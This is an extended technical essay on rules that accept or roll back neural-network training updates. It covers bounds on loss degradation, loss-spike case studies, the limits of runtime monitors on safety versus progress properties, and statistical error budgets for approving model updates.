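The total permitted degradation depends mainly on the reference value. If the program compares each proposal with the *last accepted* value, each update can worsen the value by up to $\varepsilon$, so $N$ updates can worsen it by up to $N\varepsilon$. *Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search for Vehicle Routing Problems with Transshipment Facilities* (2021) describes a similar rule for planning delivery routes, called *threshold accepting*, which Dueck and Scheuer introduced in 1990. The threshold in this rule shrinks over the run. If $\varepsilon$ falls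 in equal steps from 0.5 towards zero over 250 updates, the permitted total is about 63, compared with 125 if $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.5.

If the reference is the *initial* value, no accepted weights can have a signal above $y(w_0)+\varepsilon$, however long the run lasts. But this limit doesn't fall as the network improves. Once the loss has dropped from 2.3 to 0.3, a single update could raise it back to 2.3 and still be accepted.

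Comparing with the *best value so far* avoids this weakness. The best value never rises, so the loss again stays at most $\varepsilon$ above its starting value, and the limit falls with every new best. Dueck introduced this rule in 1993 as *record-to-record* acceptance. It limits the total rise, but it also stops the optimiser from crossing any ridge higher than $\varepsilon$ above the lowest loss it has found. Like Grippo's nonmonotone rule, it would have blocked the temporary rise in the two-variable example of the edge of stability. With a noisy signal, one measurement that is too low by chance would also make the test too strict from then on.

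The reference can also be a level the engineer sets. *Diversified Late Acceptance Search* (2018) calls this the *great deluge* rule, in which the level follows a schedule. K2-Horizon's thresholds are fixed levels, and the team notes that someone must adjust them when the normal range of the loss shifts. During the first phase of training, the loss fell to about 0.88, well below the floor of 0.97. After the data changed, the loss was still about 0.98 at the end of the second phase, where the same floor would have filtered out almost nothing.

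A fifth option keeps the last accepted value as the reference but gives each update its own tolerance $\nu_k$, chosen so that the tolerances have a finite sum $B$. Adding up the permitted rises gives

$$y(w_N)\le y(w_0)+\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\nu_k\le y(w_0)+B.$$

For example, tolerances of 0.05, 0.045, 0.0405 and so on, each 90% of the one before, add up to 0.5. The signal plus the remaining budget never increases, so if the signal has a lower bound, its accepted values converge, though possibly to a poor value. The tolerance also shrinks to about 0.000001 after a hundred updates. An engineer who expects disturbances late in the run could instead deduct only actual rises from the budget, leaving the rest for later.

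The table compares these rules with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $N=250$. The last column applies when the loss has fallen from 2.3 to 0.3 and, for the moving average, has stayed at 0.3 for ten updates.

| Reference value | Permitted rise above the start | Permitted rise in the next update |
|---|---|---|
| Last accepted value | $N\varepsilon=125$ | 0.5 |
| Moving average, $\alpha=0.1$ | $\varepsilon(1+\alpha(N-1))\approx13$ | about 1.2 |
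| Initial value | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 2.5 |
| Best value so far | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 0.5 |
| Last accepted value, shrinking tolerances | $B=0.5$ | at most 0.05 |

### A tolerance in place of a required decrease

Or's moving average closely resembles the reference in a line search that Zhang and Hager published in 2004. As *A nonmonotone proximal quasi-Newton method for multiobjective optimization* (2023) sets it out, their rule updates a count $q$ and an average $C$ of past losses:

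$$q_{k+1}=\beta q_k+1,\qquad C_{k+1}=\frac{\beta q_k C_k+f(w_{k+1})}{q_{k+1}}.$$

With $\beta=0.9$, $q$ approaches 10, so each new loss soon gets a weight of about a tenth, as in Or's average with $\alpha=0.1$. *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* (Zhang and Shum, 2026) translates this rule and Grippo's into a form that a computer can check.

Zhang and Hager's test requires the new loss to be below the average by a sufficient decrease, so the average can never rise. Or's test allows the new loss to exceed the average by up to $\varepsilon$, so the average can rise at every step.

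A test can also combine a required decrease with a tolerance. Grapiglia and Sachs (2019), in *A Generalized Worst-Case Complexity Analysis for Non-Monotone Line Searches*, add a tolerance $\nu_k$ to the right-hand side of the Armijo rule. If the required decrease is at least $\kappa$ times the squared gradient, adding up over the run gives

$$\min_{k<T}\lVert\nabla f(w_k)\rVert^2\le\frac{\Delta}{\kappa T}+\frac{1}{\kappa T}\sum_{k<T}\nu_k,$$

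where $\Delta$ is again the initial loss minus its infimum. The smallest gradient found so far tends to zero whenever the average tolerance does. A budget no larger than $\Delta$ at most doubles the number of steps in the bound. Even tolerances of $0.5/k$ are small enough, although their sum grows without limit and reaches about 3 after 250 steps. With a constant tolerance $\nu$, however, the bound never falls below $\nu/\kappa$.

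Without the required decrease, this argument fails for every choice of tolerances, because even shrinking Or's $\varepsilon$ to zero would only prevent the loss from rising and wouldn't guarantee that it falls.

### Updates that fail again and again

A rollback restores the conditions that led to the bad update, so the optimiser may propose it again. Suppose Or's controller supervises gradient descent on $w^2$ from $w=1$ with learning rate 1.1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The optimiser proposes $-1.2$, where the loss is 1.44, and the controller rejects it because the limit is 1.1. Every later proposal is the same, so $w$ stays at 1, although the theorem holds throughout. With minibatches the proposals vary, but repeated rejections don't loosen the limit, because rejected measurements don't change the reference.

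This happened for a while during the K2-Horizon run. After a spike near step 199,555, the program resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of the first ten attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked again within a few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got past this point, but new spikes appeared later. The run then returned to the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, until a rollback to step 200,000 let training continue. The team deliberately set no limit on these repeats, because engineers can use repeated failure at one step as a sign that the checkpoint may be at fault.

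Developers therefore often change something when they roll back, such as the data or the learning rate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that simple rollbacks did not stop spikes from recurring in its models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights. These are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. When a spike occurs, the training program now rolls back a short way and temporarily routes tokens using slightly older weights. Each step then takes about 20% longer, but this happens so rarely that the added training time is negligible. The developers say they don't fully understand why the method works.

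Changing the data after a rollback may not prevent another loss spike. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) reproduced spikes in small language models. Skipping the batches that triggered them and restoring an earlier optimiser state only postponed the next spike. Hiding the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but slowed learning. They concluded that the fault lay partly in the weights or the optimiser state, and a recent checkpoint would preserve it.

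### Damage that passes the test

Or's controller can completely miss a slow decline in performance. If the probe loss rises by $r$ at every step, the reference rises at the same rate, and the gap between them settles at $r/\alpha$. The controller never rejects an update as long as $r\le\alpha\varepsilon$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, that allows the loss to rise by 0.05 per step, or 5 over a hundred steps.

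Real declines can be far slower. Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million weights for about 730,000 steps. Two runs had nearly identical losses for most of that time, but then the one with the higher learning rate stopped improving, and its loss rose steadily and never recovered. If such a loss rose by 5 over just 1% of the run, it would rise by about 0.0007 per step, far below what the controller would detect.

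The loss rose because the scores that the last layer assigns to possible next tokens had become too large for 16-bit arithmetic to represent the differences between them accurately. This problem had been growing long before the loss rose, so recent snapshots would all have contained the same overgrown weights. Comparing the loss with its best value so far would have limited the rise to $\varepsilon$, but the program would have had to reject one update after another. Either computing the last layer at higher precision or training that layer with SGD and momentum instead of AdamW prevented the rise.

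The probe can also miss damage because it contains so few examples. With 16 examples and a reference equal to the current loss, the loss on one example can rise by 8 without the average rising by more than 0.5. If Or's 16 images are a random sample from ten equally common classes, nearly two classes on average have no image in the probe. The network could lose its ability to recognise those classes while every update still passed.

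Even a much larger sample may not help if the loss is the wrong signal. During later training of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-weight model, scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points at one checkpoint, with no corresponding spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team evaluated. A rule based on the training loss would have kept the weak checkpoint, which would have been the finished model if the run had ended there.

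### Steps between measurements

To save computation, Or suggests measuring the probe only intermittently. If the program measures every $q$ steps, the theorem applies only to the measured weights and does not limit the loss in between. For gradient descent on $w^2$ with learning rate 1.1, each step multiplies the loss by 1.44, so with $q=10$ the loss grows from 1 to about 38 before the first measurement.

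The rollback then discards up to $q-1$ good updates along with the bad one. The program must snapshot only weights that have passed the test, since otherwise it might restore damaged ones. Any updates after the last test might also have damaged the weights, so an engineer should end the run on a measurement or keep the last weights that passed.

Measuring less often lowers the bound on the total rise, but it doesn't make the updates safer. The bound falls because the rule has fewer chances to accept a rise. Over 250 steps with $q=10$, there are only 25 tests, so the permitted rise at tested weights falls from about 13 to 1.7.

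During K2-Horizon's training, which was checked every half hour, the loss once rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run continued for 433 steps after the spike began, then resumed from a checkpoint more than 2,000 steps before the spike. The delay in rolling back wasted computation but did no lasting harm, because the finished model contains none of the discarded updates.

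### What Or's experiments tested

Or's experiments tested the controller on two small problems. The first was training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The second was training a small Transformer to predict the next character in a text that repeated a single phrase. Each run used AdamW for 250 steps. From step 120, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps to imitate a catastrophic failure. For each of 20 random seeds, a run with the controller and a run without it started from the same weights and used the minibatches in the same order.

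Without the controller, ResNet-18's probe loss jumped and then fell slowly, at a rate that varied widely between seeds. The controller lowered the peak and returned the loss to normal sooner, with much less variation between seeds. The Transformer showed the same pattern. ResNet-18's weights also stayed unusually large after the disturbance without the controller, but returned to their normal size with it. The controller rarely rejected updates outside the disturbance.

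These runs support the claim that the controller can recover from a sudden, artificial failure. They show less about its value in ordinary training, because none of the failures arose naturally and the runs were short. At 128 images per step, 250 steps cover 32,000 images, which is less than one pass through CIFAR-10's training set. Or's paper presents the results as curves, without final accuracies, and doesn't give the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$.

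The only measured comparison was with training without any protection. According to Or, a simpler rollback rule based on the training loss reacted late and often gave false alarms, but the paper provides no measurements of this. The experiments also did not test gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length and would have cancelled most of the 300-fold increase. The K2 team clipped gradients throughout its runs.

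The disturbance was also milder than a 300-fold increase in step length, because AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Consider a weight whose gradient is always 1, with the default settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. When the gradient jumps to 300 at step 120, the running average $m$ rises from 1 to 30.9. The average of the squared gradients, after AdamW's correction for early steps, rises from 1 to about 797, whose square root is 28. The step is therefore 1.1 times as long as before, rising to about 2.3 times by the end of the ten steps. If the gradient instead changes sign at random, ordinary steps are shorter, and the first amplified one is about 4.6 times the usual length.

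The after-effects may matter more. Once the gradient returns to 1, $m$ soon does too, but the average of squared gradients still contains ten values of 90,000. By step 170 the weight moves at about a twentieth of its normal speed, and at step 250 at about a sixtieth. AdamW's inflated average may therefore partly explain why the uncontrolled runs recovered slowly, and rolling back the optimiser state removes it.

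This protection depends on rejecting the first amplified update. A step only 1.1 times as long as usual could easily pass the test, and the snapshot would then preserve the inflated average. In the run that Or plots, the signal crossed the tolerance at step 120, so the program caught the disturbance immediately. Or doesn't report runs that restored only the weights or only the optimiser state. Those runs would show how much each contributed to the recovery.

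## What a monitor can enforce: bounds but not progress

Or's acceptance rule limits the damage from each update, whatever the optimiser proposes. Research on computer security shows why no rule guarantees progress on the same terms, though such a rule would be far more useful. A program that only accepts or rejects updates can enforce bounds on them, but it can't make progress if the optimiser never proposes a good one.

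### Safety and progress on sequences of states

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats for ever. In training, a state consists of the weights, the optimiser state and the monitor's records, such as the reference value. A *property* is a set of such sequences, those that count as acceptable.

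A property $P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ outside it goes wrong at an identifiable point:

$$\sigma\notin P\ \Rightarrow\ \text{for some } i,\ \ \sigma_{\le i}\,\beta\notin P\ \text{ for every } \beta.$$

Here $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the run up to state $i$, and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. $P$ is a progress property (a *liveness* property, in their terms) if every finite run can still succeed:

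$$\text{for every finite } \alpha \text{ there is a } \beta \text{ such that } \alpha\beta\in P.$$

"No accepted update raises the signal by more than 0.5" is a safety property. If the update accepted at step 40 raises the signal from 0.3 to 0.9, the claim is false whatever happens later. "The gradient tends to zero" is a progress property, as long as the loss has a stationary point, because the sequence could still jump to that point and stay there even after a million bad steps. The definition allows any continuation, including one the optimiser might never produce.

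*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends the distinction to properties that give each run a number, such as a cost. For example, once the training loss has reached 5, the highest loss of the run can't be below 5. But no finite part of a run restricts what value the gradient will approach.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property and a progress property. For example, a requirement might be that the loss must get below 0.5 and must not rise before then. The safety part forbids the loss from rising before it gets below 0.5, and the progress part requires it to get there eventually.

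The safety and liveness parts of a requirement can conflict. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, calls them *machine closed* if every finite run that obeys the safety part can be extended to one that satisfies both. Comparing each proposal with the best value so far can break this condition, because the optimiser cannot cross a ridge that rises above that value by more than the tolerance. If it can reach the target only by crossing such a ridge, the bound makes the target unreachable.

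*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) explains that safety and progress also need different kinds of proof. A safety proof, such as the proof of Or's theorem, uses an *invariant*, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A progress proof needs a quantity that can't keep decreasing forever. In the bound on the number of gradient descent steps, that quantity was the loss, which could fall only by a limited amount, and each step with a large gradient used up part of that amount. Or's rule doesn't require any decrease, so it provides no such quantity.

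### Monitors that can only halt a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and many protections in operating systems work this way. Schneider identified three conditions that any rule must meet for such a monitor to enforce it:

1. The rule must judge each run on its own. This excludes claims about many runs together, such as the SGD bound on the *expected* squared gradient, which averages over all the minibatches that the program might have drawn.
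2. If the rule rejects a finite run, it must also reject every continuation. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
3. If the rule rejects an infinite run, it must already reject some finite part of it, because the monitor has to act at some particular step.

If a run breaks the rule, then by the third condition the run up to some step already breaks it, and by the second condition so does every continuation from that step. This is the definition of a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties.

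A monitor that works by halting runs cannot enforce the property "the gradient tends to zero". Any run it halts could have satisfied the property later, and if it halts none, it enforces nothing.

### Monitors that hold updates back

More powerful monitors can enforce some progress properties. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses *edit automata*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It requires enforcement to be *sound*, meaning that the output always has the desired property, and *transparent*, meaning that a run that already has the property passes through unchanged.

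An edit automaton is a monitor that can suppress a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened. Once the series turns out to be acceptable, the monitor inserts all of it into the output. Databases use the same idea for transactions.

A training program could keep a released copy of the weights separate from a working copy. A monitor could then enforce the property "if the released weights ever change, their loss eventually falls below 0.5". This is a progress property, because after any finite run the loss could still fall below 0.5. The monitor would withhold every update until the working copy's loss falls below 0.5, then release them all. But if the working copy's loss never falls that low, the released weights never change, and the property still holds.

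Ligatti and colleagues show that this method works for *infinite renewal properties*, provided that a program can check whether a finite run is acceptable and that the empty run is acceptable. For a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its *prefixes*, the finite runs that begin it, are acceptable. Edit automata can go beyond this class only in the rare case where a single acceptable continuation remains and the monitor can compute it.

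"The gradient tends to zero" isn't a renewal property, whichever finite runs we count as acceptable. Suppose it were, and start with a run whose gradient is always zero. It has an acceptable prefix, so cut the run there, add one state with a gradient of 1, and continue with zeros. The gradient of the new run also tends to zero, so the run has another acceptable prefix that includes the added state. Cut it there, add another state with a gradient of 1, and repeat this forever. The resulting run has infinitely many acceptable prefixes, so its gradient should tend to zero, but it keeps returning to 1. The rare case doesn't apply either, because every finite run has many continuations in which the gradient tends to zero. So even an edit automaton can't enforce this kind of convergence.

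### Where a rollback monitor stands

Or's controller rejects an update and lets the optimiser try again, whereas Schneider's monitors halt the program. Schneider also considered letting the program try again and found that this doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable properties. Edit automata can enforce more properties because they wait before deciding, but Or's controller decides immediately. The guarded learned optimiser was closer to an edit automaton in this respect, because it took ten steps before each comparison.

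*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) classifies actions by whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both, or only observe them. For example, a monitor can suppress a user's input but not insert it. Similarly, a rollback monitor can discard a bad update and restore earlier weights, but it has no method for computing a good update.

No acceptance rule can guarantee progress if the optimiser never proposes a useful update. Suppose gradient descent on $w^2$ starts at $w=1$ with the learning rate set to zero. The optimiser proposes $w=1$ at every step, so accepting and rejecting have the same result, and the gradient stays at 2. Convergence proofs for line searches avoid this problem by also requiring that proposed steps point downhill and aren't arbitrarily short.

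### The objection from deadlines

Engineers would be satisfied if the loss fell below 0.5 within 1,000 steps, and they don't need the gradient to vanish in the limit. Requiring the loss to fall by a deadline is a safety property, because a run that misses the deadline has permanently failed. Henzinger (1992) observes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a requirement for something good to happen within a set time has many characteristics of safety. If monitors can enforce safety properties, it seems they should be able to enforce success by a deadline.

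By Schneider's theorem, every property that a halting monitor can enforce is a safety property, but there are some safety properties that it can't enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the halt.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes precise what a monitor can enforce by separating the actions it can block from those it can only observe. To enforce a property, the monitor must be able to block an action before a violation becomes unavoidable. For example, a monitor can enforce "no login within three clock ticks of a failure" because it can block the login. It can't enforce "every request leads to a delivery within three ticks" because, if no delivery occurs, the fourth tick breaks the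 rule, and the monitor can't block a clock tick.

Whether a monitor can enforce a training deadline, for example one of 1,000 steps, depends on what counts as a step. If every proposal counts, including rejected ones, the thousandth proposal uses up the budget whether or not the monitor accepts it. If only accepted updates count, the monitor can avoid missing the deadline by accepting 999 updates and rejecting all the rest, so that the thousandth step never happens. The monitor does not lower the loss in either case.

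The monitor can sometimes detect failure early. Suppose that no update can lower the loss by more than 0.01. If the loss is still 2 after 851 steps, the remaining 149 can lower it only to 0.51, so the run is certain to miss the target. Stopping the run at that point saves computation but doesn't produce a trained network.

A convergence theorem with a rate also sets a deadline. In the worked example, gradient descent reaches a gradient norm of 0.01 within 2 million steps. Meeting this deadline is formally a safety property too, but the proof that gradient descent meets it depends on the size and direction of the steps. Calling it a safety property doesn't settle the important question of whether anything in the system can make training meet the deadline.

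### The rule that rejects everything

A rule that rejects every update satisfies every bound on accepted updates, because no accepted update exists to violate one. This includes the bounds for all five kinds of reference value, with any tolerance. Training under this rule makes no progress, so a ten-class classifier that starts by guessing uniformly keeps its loss of 2.3.

Schneider describes a similar limiting case, in which a monitor could enforce any safety rule by permitting no runs at all, because making a safety rule stricter never causes a violation of the original rule. Khoury and Hallé find that the problem extends beyond safety. A monitor that may suppress any action and need not preserve good runs can produce no output and so enforce every property that the empty run satisfies. They argue that a better definition of enforcement would limit how much a monitor may remove.

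A rule that rejects everything isn't transparent, because it also discards good updates. Or's rule is transparent, since it keeps every update within the tolerance. But an optimiser with a learning rate of zero passes Or's test at every step without learning anything, so a high acceptance rate isn't evidence of progress.

### A fallback with a proof

A monitor can guarantee progress if it has its own source of good proposals. Control engineers use this idea in the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It combines a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify with a simpler, trusted one, and switches to the simpler one when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) presents Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

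*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting as an example. Suppose engineers have proved that a bubble sort program is correct but can't verify a much faster one. The system runs the fast program with a time limit, allows it only to rearrange the items, and checks whether its output is in order. If the fast program fails or takes too long, the system uses bubble sort instead.

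For 1,000 items, bubble sort needs at most 499,500 comparisons and the check needs 999. If the fast program may run for as long as 20,000 comparisons take, the system always finishes within the time of about 520,500 comparisons. The monitor can meet this deadline because it switches to bubble sort while there is still enough time for bubble sort to finish.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws developed for the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

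In training, gradient descent could serve as the fallback. Suppose that $L=10$, the initial loss is 10 above its infimum, and the engineer wants a gradient of $\varepsilon=0.01$ within 3 million steps. If the loss is $D$ above its infimum, gradient descent needs at most $2LD/\varepsilon^2=200{,}000\,D$ steps. An untrusted optimiser can therefore run first, as long as it leaves enough steps for gradient descent.

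The limit on how far the loss can rise determines how long the optimiser can safely run before the fallback takes over. Suppose the monitor tracks the exact training loss and rejects any update that raises it more than 0.5 above its best value so far. $D$ then never exceeds 10.5, so the fallback needs at most 2.1 million steps, and the optimiser can safely run for the first 900,000. With Or's moving average, $\alpha=0.1$ and the same tolerance, the loss could rise so much in the worst case that the optimiser can safely run for only 90 steps. A monitor that tracks the current loss can let the optimiser run longer if the loss has fallen. If the optimiser has brought $D$ down to 1, the fallback needs only 200,000 steps, so the optimiser can continue until step 2.8 million.

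These guarantees are only as strong as the theorem about the fallback. That theorem requires exact losses and a known smoothness constant, and it guarantees only a small gradient, which the stuck one-weight ReLU network has from the start.

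## Acceptance when the signal is a noisy estimate

All the bounds on accepted updates so far apply to the number that the program measures, the average loss on the probe, $y(w)$. An engineer usually wants to control the *expected loss* $R(w)$, the network's average loss over all the examples it might be given. Or's theorem holds exactly for $y$, but it limits $R$ only to the extent that $R$ and $y$ agree.

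### What sixteen examples can measure

If the losses on single examples have standard deviation $s$, the average over $n$ randomly drawn examples typically differs from $R(w)$ by about $s/\sqrt n$, the *standard error*. With $s=1$ and Or's 16 examples, the standard error is 0.25. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 10,000 examples.

An acceptance rule compares the loss at two settings of the weights, which is easier than estimating either loss accurately. Or's probe always contains the same examples, so an unusually hard image raises the loss both before and after an update, and most of its effect cancels. The remaining error depends on how much the change in loss varies between examples. If the standard deviation of that change is 0.2, the standard error of the measured change is 0.05. An update that raises the expected loss by 0.02 then appears to lower it about one time in three.

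A seriously harmful update is easier to detect, but the rule can still accept it. Suppose an update raises the expected loss by 0.75, the changes on single examples have a standard deviation of 1, and the reference equals the current probe loss. With a tolerance of 0.5, the rule accepts this update about 16% of the time. A probe of this size is suitable for detecting the sudden failures in Or's experiments, where the loss jumps, but it can't establish that an ordinary update has helped.

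### Reusing the same examples

These calculations assume that the weights don't depend on which examples are in the probe. That stops being true once the rule has rejected some updates because of those examples.

Suppose an optimiser proposes 250 small random updates, none of which changes the expected loss. Each changes the probe loss by a random amount with standard deviation 0.01. A strict rule that keeps only updates that lower the probe loss accepts about half of them, with an average fall of 0.008. By the end the probe loss has fallen by about 1, although the expected loss has not changed. Evaluating the network on a fresh probe would reveal this. A more selective rule makes its own probe loss a less reliable estimate of the expected loss. Or's rule with a tolerance of 0.5 would accept all 250 updates, so it would introduce no such bias.

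Two methods from 2015 limit this bias when people reuse a test set many times. The *reusable holdout*, by Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average score on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it reports only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. Otherwise, it reports the held-out score with added noise and deducts from a budget for such answers.

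Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* was designed for the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. It reports a new best score only if a submission beats the old one by at least a step $\eta$, and otherwise repeats the old score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the leaderboard can change at most $1/\eta$ times, so $k$ submissions can produce only about $(k/\eta)^{1/\eta}$ different histories. A test set of about $\log(k/\eta)/\eta^3$ examples is enough to make the scores accurate to within $\eta$ in all those histories at once. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the error $\eta$ is about 0.1, ignoring constants, compared with about 0.02 if the competitors had fixed all their submissions in advance.

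If training uses the probe only to accept or reject updates, the pattern of those decisions is all the information about the probe that can reach the weights. A run of 250 steps with at most ten rejections has only about $2\times10^{17}$ possible patterns. For a loss between 0 and 1, *Hoeffding's inequality* says that the average over $n$ examples falls more than $t$ below the expected loss with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Summing this bound over all the patterns shows that a probe of 10,000 examples understates the final expected loss by less than 0.05, with probability at least 95%. With 16 examples, the same calculation gives an error bound of 1.2, which is more than the whole range of the loss.

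### AlphaGo Zero's gate

Some systems can generate new evidence each time they decide whether to accept an update. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself. After every 1,000 training steps, a new version of its network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best version also generated the games used for further training, so a bad replacement could have harmed later versions too.

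Against an equally strong opponent, a new version wins 200 of 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It therefore passes the 220-win threshold about 2% of the time, or nearly 3% if exactly 220 wins is enough. One of AlphaGo Zero's training runs produced 700 versions over 700,000 steps. If each had been only as strong as the one it was tested against, about 14 would have passed.

The gate also rejected real improvements. A version that would win 52% of games in the long run had only about a one in ten chance of passing, and one that would win 55% had about a one in two chance.

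DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, had no gate and always generated games with the latest weights of a single, continually updated network. It beat AlphaGo Zero in a match, so strong play evidently didn't require the gate. The match doesn't show whether the gate helped or harmed AlphaGo Zero, because the programs differed in other ways.

### Decline through approved updates

Even if each approved update is nearly harmless, a long series of them can do serious damage. Drug regulators call this *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug only has to be shown to be not much worse than the last one approved.

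*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in diagnostic software. It judges each model by its *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients it detects, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. It counts an update as acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 0.05 and at least one rises.

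In one simulation, each proposed model was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Every proposal was acceptable compared with the model before it, but two in a row together lowered both measures by 0.0125. The simulation ran for 200 rounds, and the sample of patients used for each test started at 200 and grew.

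When the policy compared each proposal only with the last approved model, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, and the policy approved about 10 models on average, including the original. Another policy, which required each proposal to be acceptable compared with every model approved earlier, ended with a sensitivity of 0.778 and about 2 approved models, so it typically accepted one update.

The tolerance alone can cause such a decline, as it did with exact measurements when each update was allowed to worsen the last accepted value. Sampling error adds to the risk, because a proposal that is worse than the tolerance allows can pass by chance. The stricter policy therefore also set the level of each test so that the expected number of these bad approvals in any window of about 15 rounds was at most 0.2.

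The best reference depended on what the developer proposed. The table gives the approved model's average sensitivity over the whole run in three of the simulations by Feng and colleagues.

| Proposals compared with | Steady decline | Alternating decline and improvement | Rapid improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Initial model | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.779 |
| Last approved model | 0.761 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
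| All earlier approved models | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.753 |

Comparison with all earlier models came close to the best policy in the first two cases but was slower to adopt large improvements. Comparison with the initial model worked well in the first and third cases, but when proposals alternated, it let the approved model get worse after improving, because the poor initial model was easy to beat.

The window also weakens the guarantee. A limit of 0.2 bad approvals per window allows two or three over 200 rounds, and the allowed total keeps growing with more rounds. Feng and colleagues could have used an infinitely long window, but then each test would permanently use up part of the allowance. Later tests would become so strict that almost nothing would pass, a problem statisticians call *alpha-death*.

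### An error budget for the whole run

An engineer who accepts this loss of power can get a permanent guarantee. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* (2003) is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after finding a formal proof that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, October 2025, revised 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test.

Let $U(w)$ be the average score of a model with weights $w$, where each score is between 0 and 1 and higher is better. A *false acceptance* occurs when the program adopts a candidate whose $U$ is no higher than the current model's. Before attempt $k$, the program fixes the candidate, the current model, the test and an error level $\alpha_k$. Only then does it draw fresh examples and score both models on them. (These levels are unrelated to the weight $\alpha$ in Or's moving average.)

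The levels must add up to no more than a chosen budget $\delta$. One suitable choice is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\Bigl(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\Bigr).$$

The sum of the first $K$ levels is $\delta(1-\frac1{K+1})$, so the total never exceeds $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, the first level is 0.025, the second is about 0.0083 and the tenth is about 0.00045.

Under these rules, the probability that the program ever makes a false acceptance is at most $\delta$. To prove this, consider everything that has happened before attempt $k$. If the candidate is no better than the current model, a valid test on fresh examples accepts it with probability at most $\alpha_k$, whatever that history was. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which mathematicians call the *union bound*. Therefore

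$$\Pr(\text{any false acceptance})\le\sum_{k}\Pr(\text{false acceptance at attempt }k)\le\sum_k\alpha_k\le\delta.$$

The attempts don't have to be independent. Later candidates can depend on earlier results, provided that each candidate is tested on fresh examples that played no part in choosing it.

Testing each candidate at a fixed 5% level puts no useful limit on the chance of a false acceptance over a long run. If 40 candidates in a row are useless and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 87%.

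As long as $U$ stays the same, every accepted update is a real improvement with probability at least $1-\delta$. The model's average score then never falls, and unlike Or's bound, this guarantee doesn't loosen as the number of accepted updates grows. But it doesn't ensure any progress, because it also holds for a program that rejects every update.

The tests can even allow the program to check the results as they come in. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate in each comparison. If $X_i$ is the candidate's score minus the current model's on example $i$, the money after $n$ examples is

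$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i).$$

If the candidate is no better, this amount doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. The program can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the amount reaches $1/\alpha_k$. An ordinary fixed-sample test would be invalid if someone checked it repeatedly and stopped at a favourable moment.

### Tests of the error budget

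Wu and colleagues tried the method on a real training run. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, for 90 passes with a learning rate of 0.1. They then trained three copies of the resulting checkpoint for 20 more passes, each at a different learning rate. The program picked the copy that did best on a development set and compared it with the checkpoint on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images.

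The chosen copy had used a learning rate of 0.01. It was right on 3,941 draws that the old checkpoint got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the old checkpoint got right. That is a gain of 11.9 percentage points, and the program accepted the copy. Three more copies then trained from the new checkpoint, and the best of them appeared to gain 0.43 points on the development set. But on the fresh draws, it was right 401 times when its parent was wrong, and wrong 405 times when its parent was right, so the program refused it.

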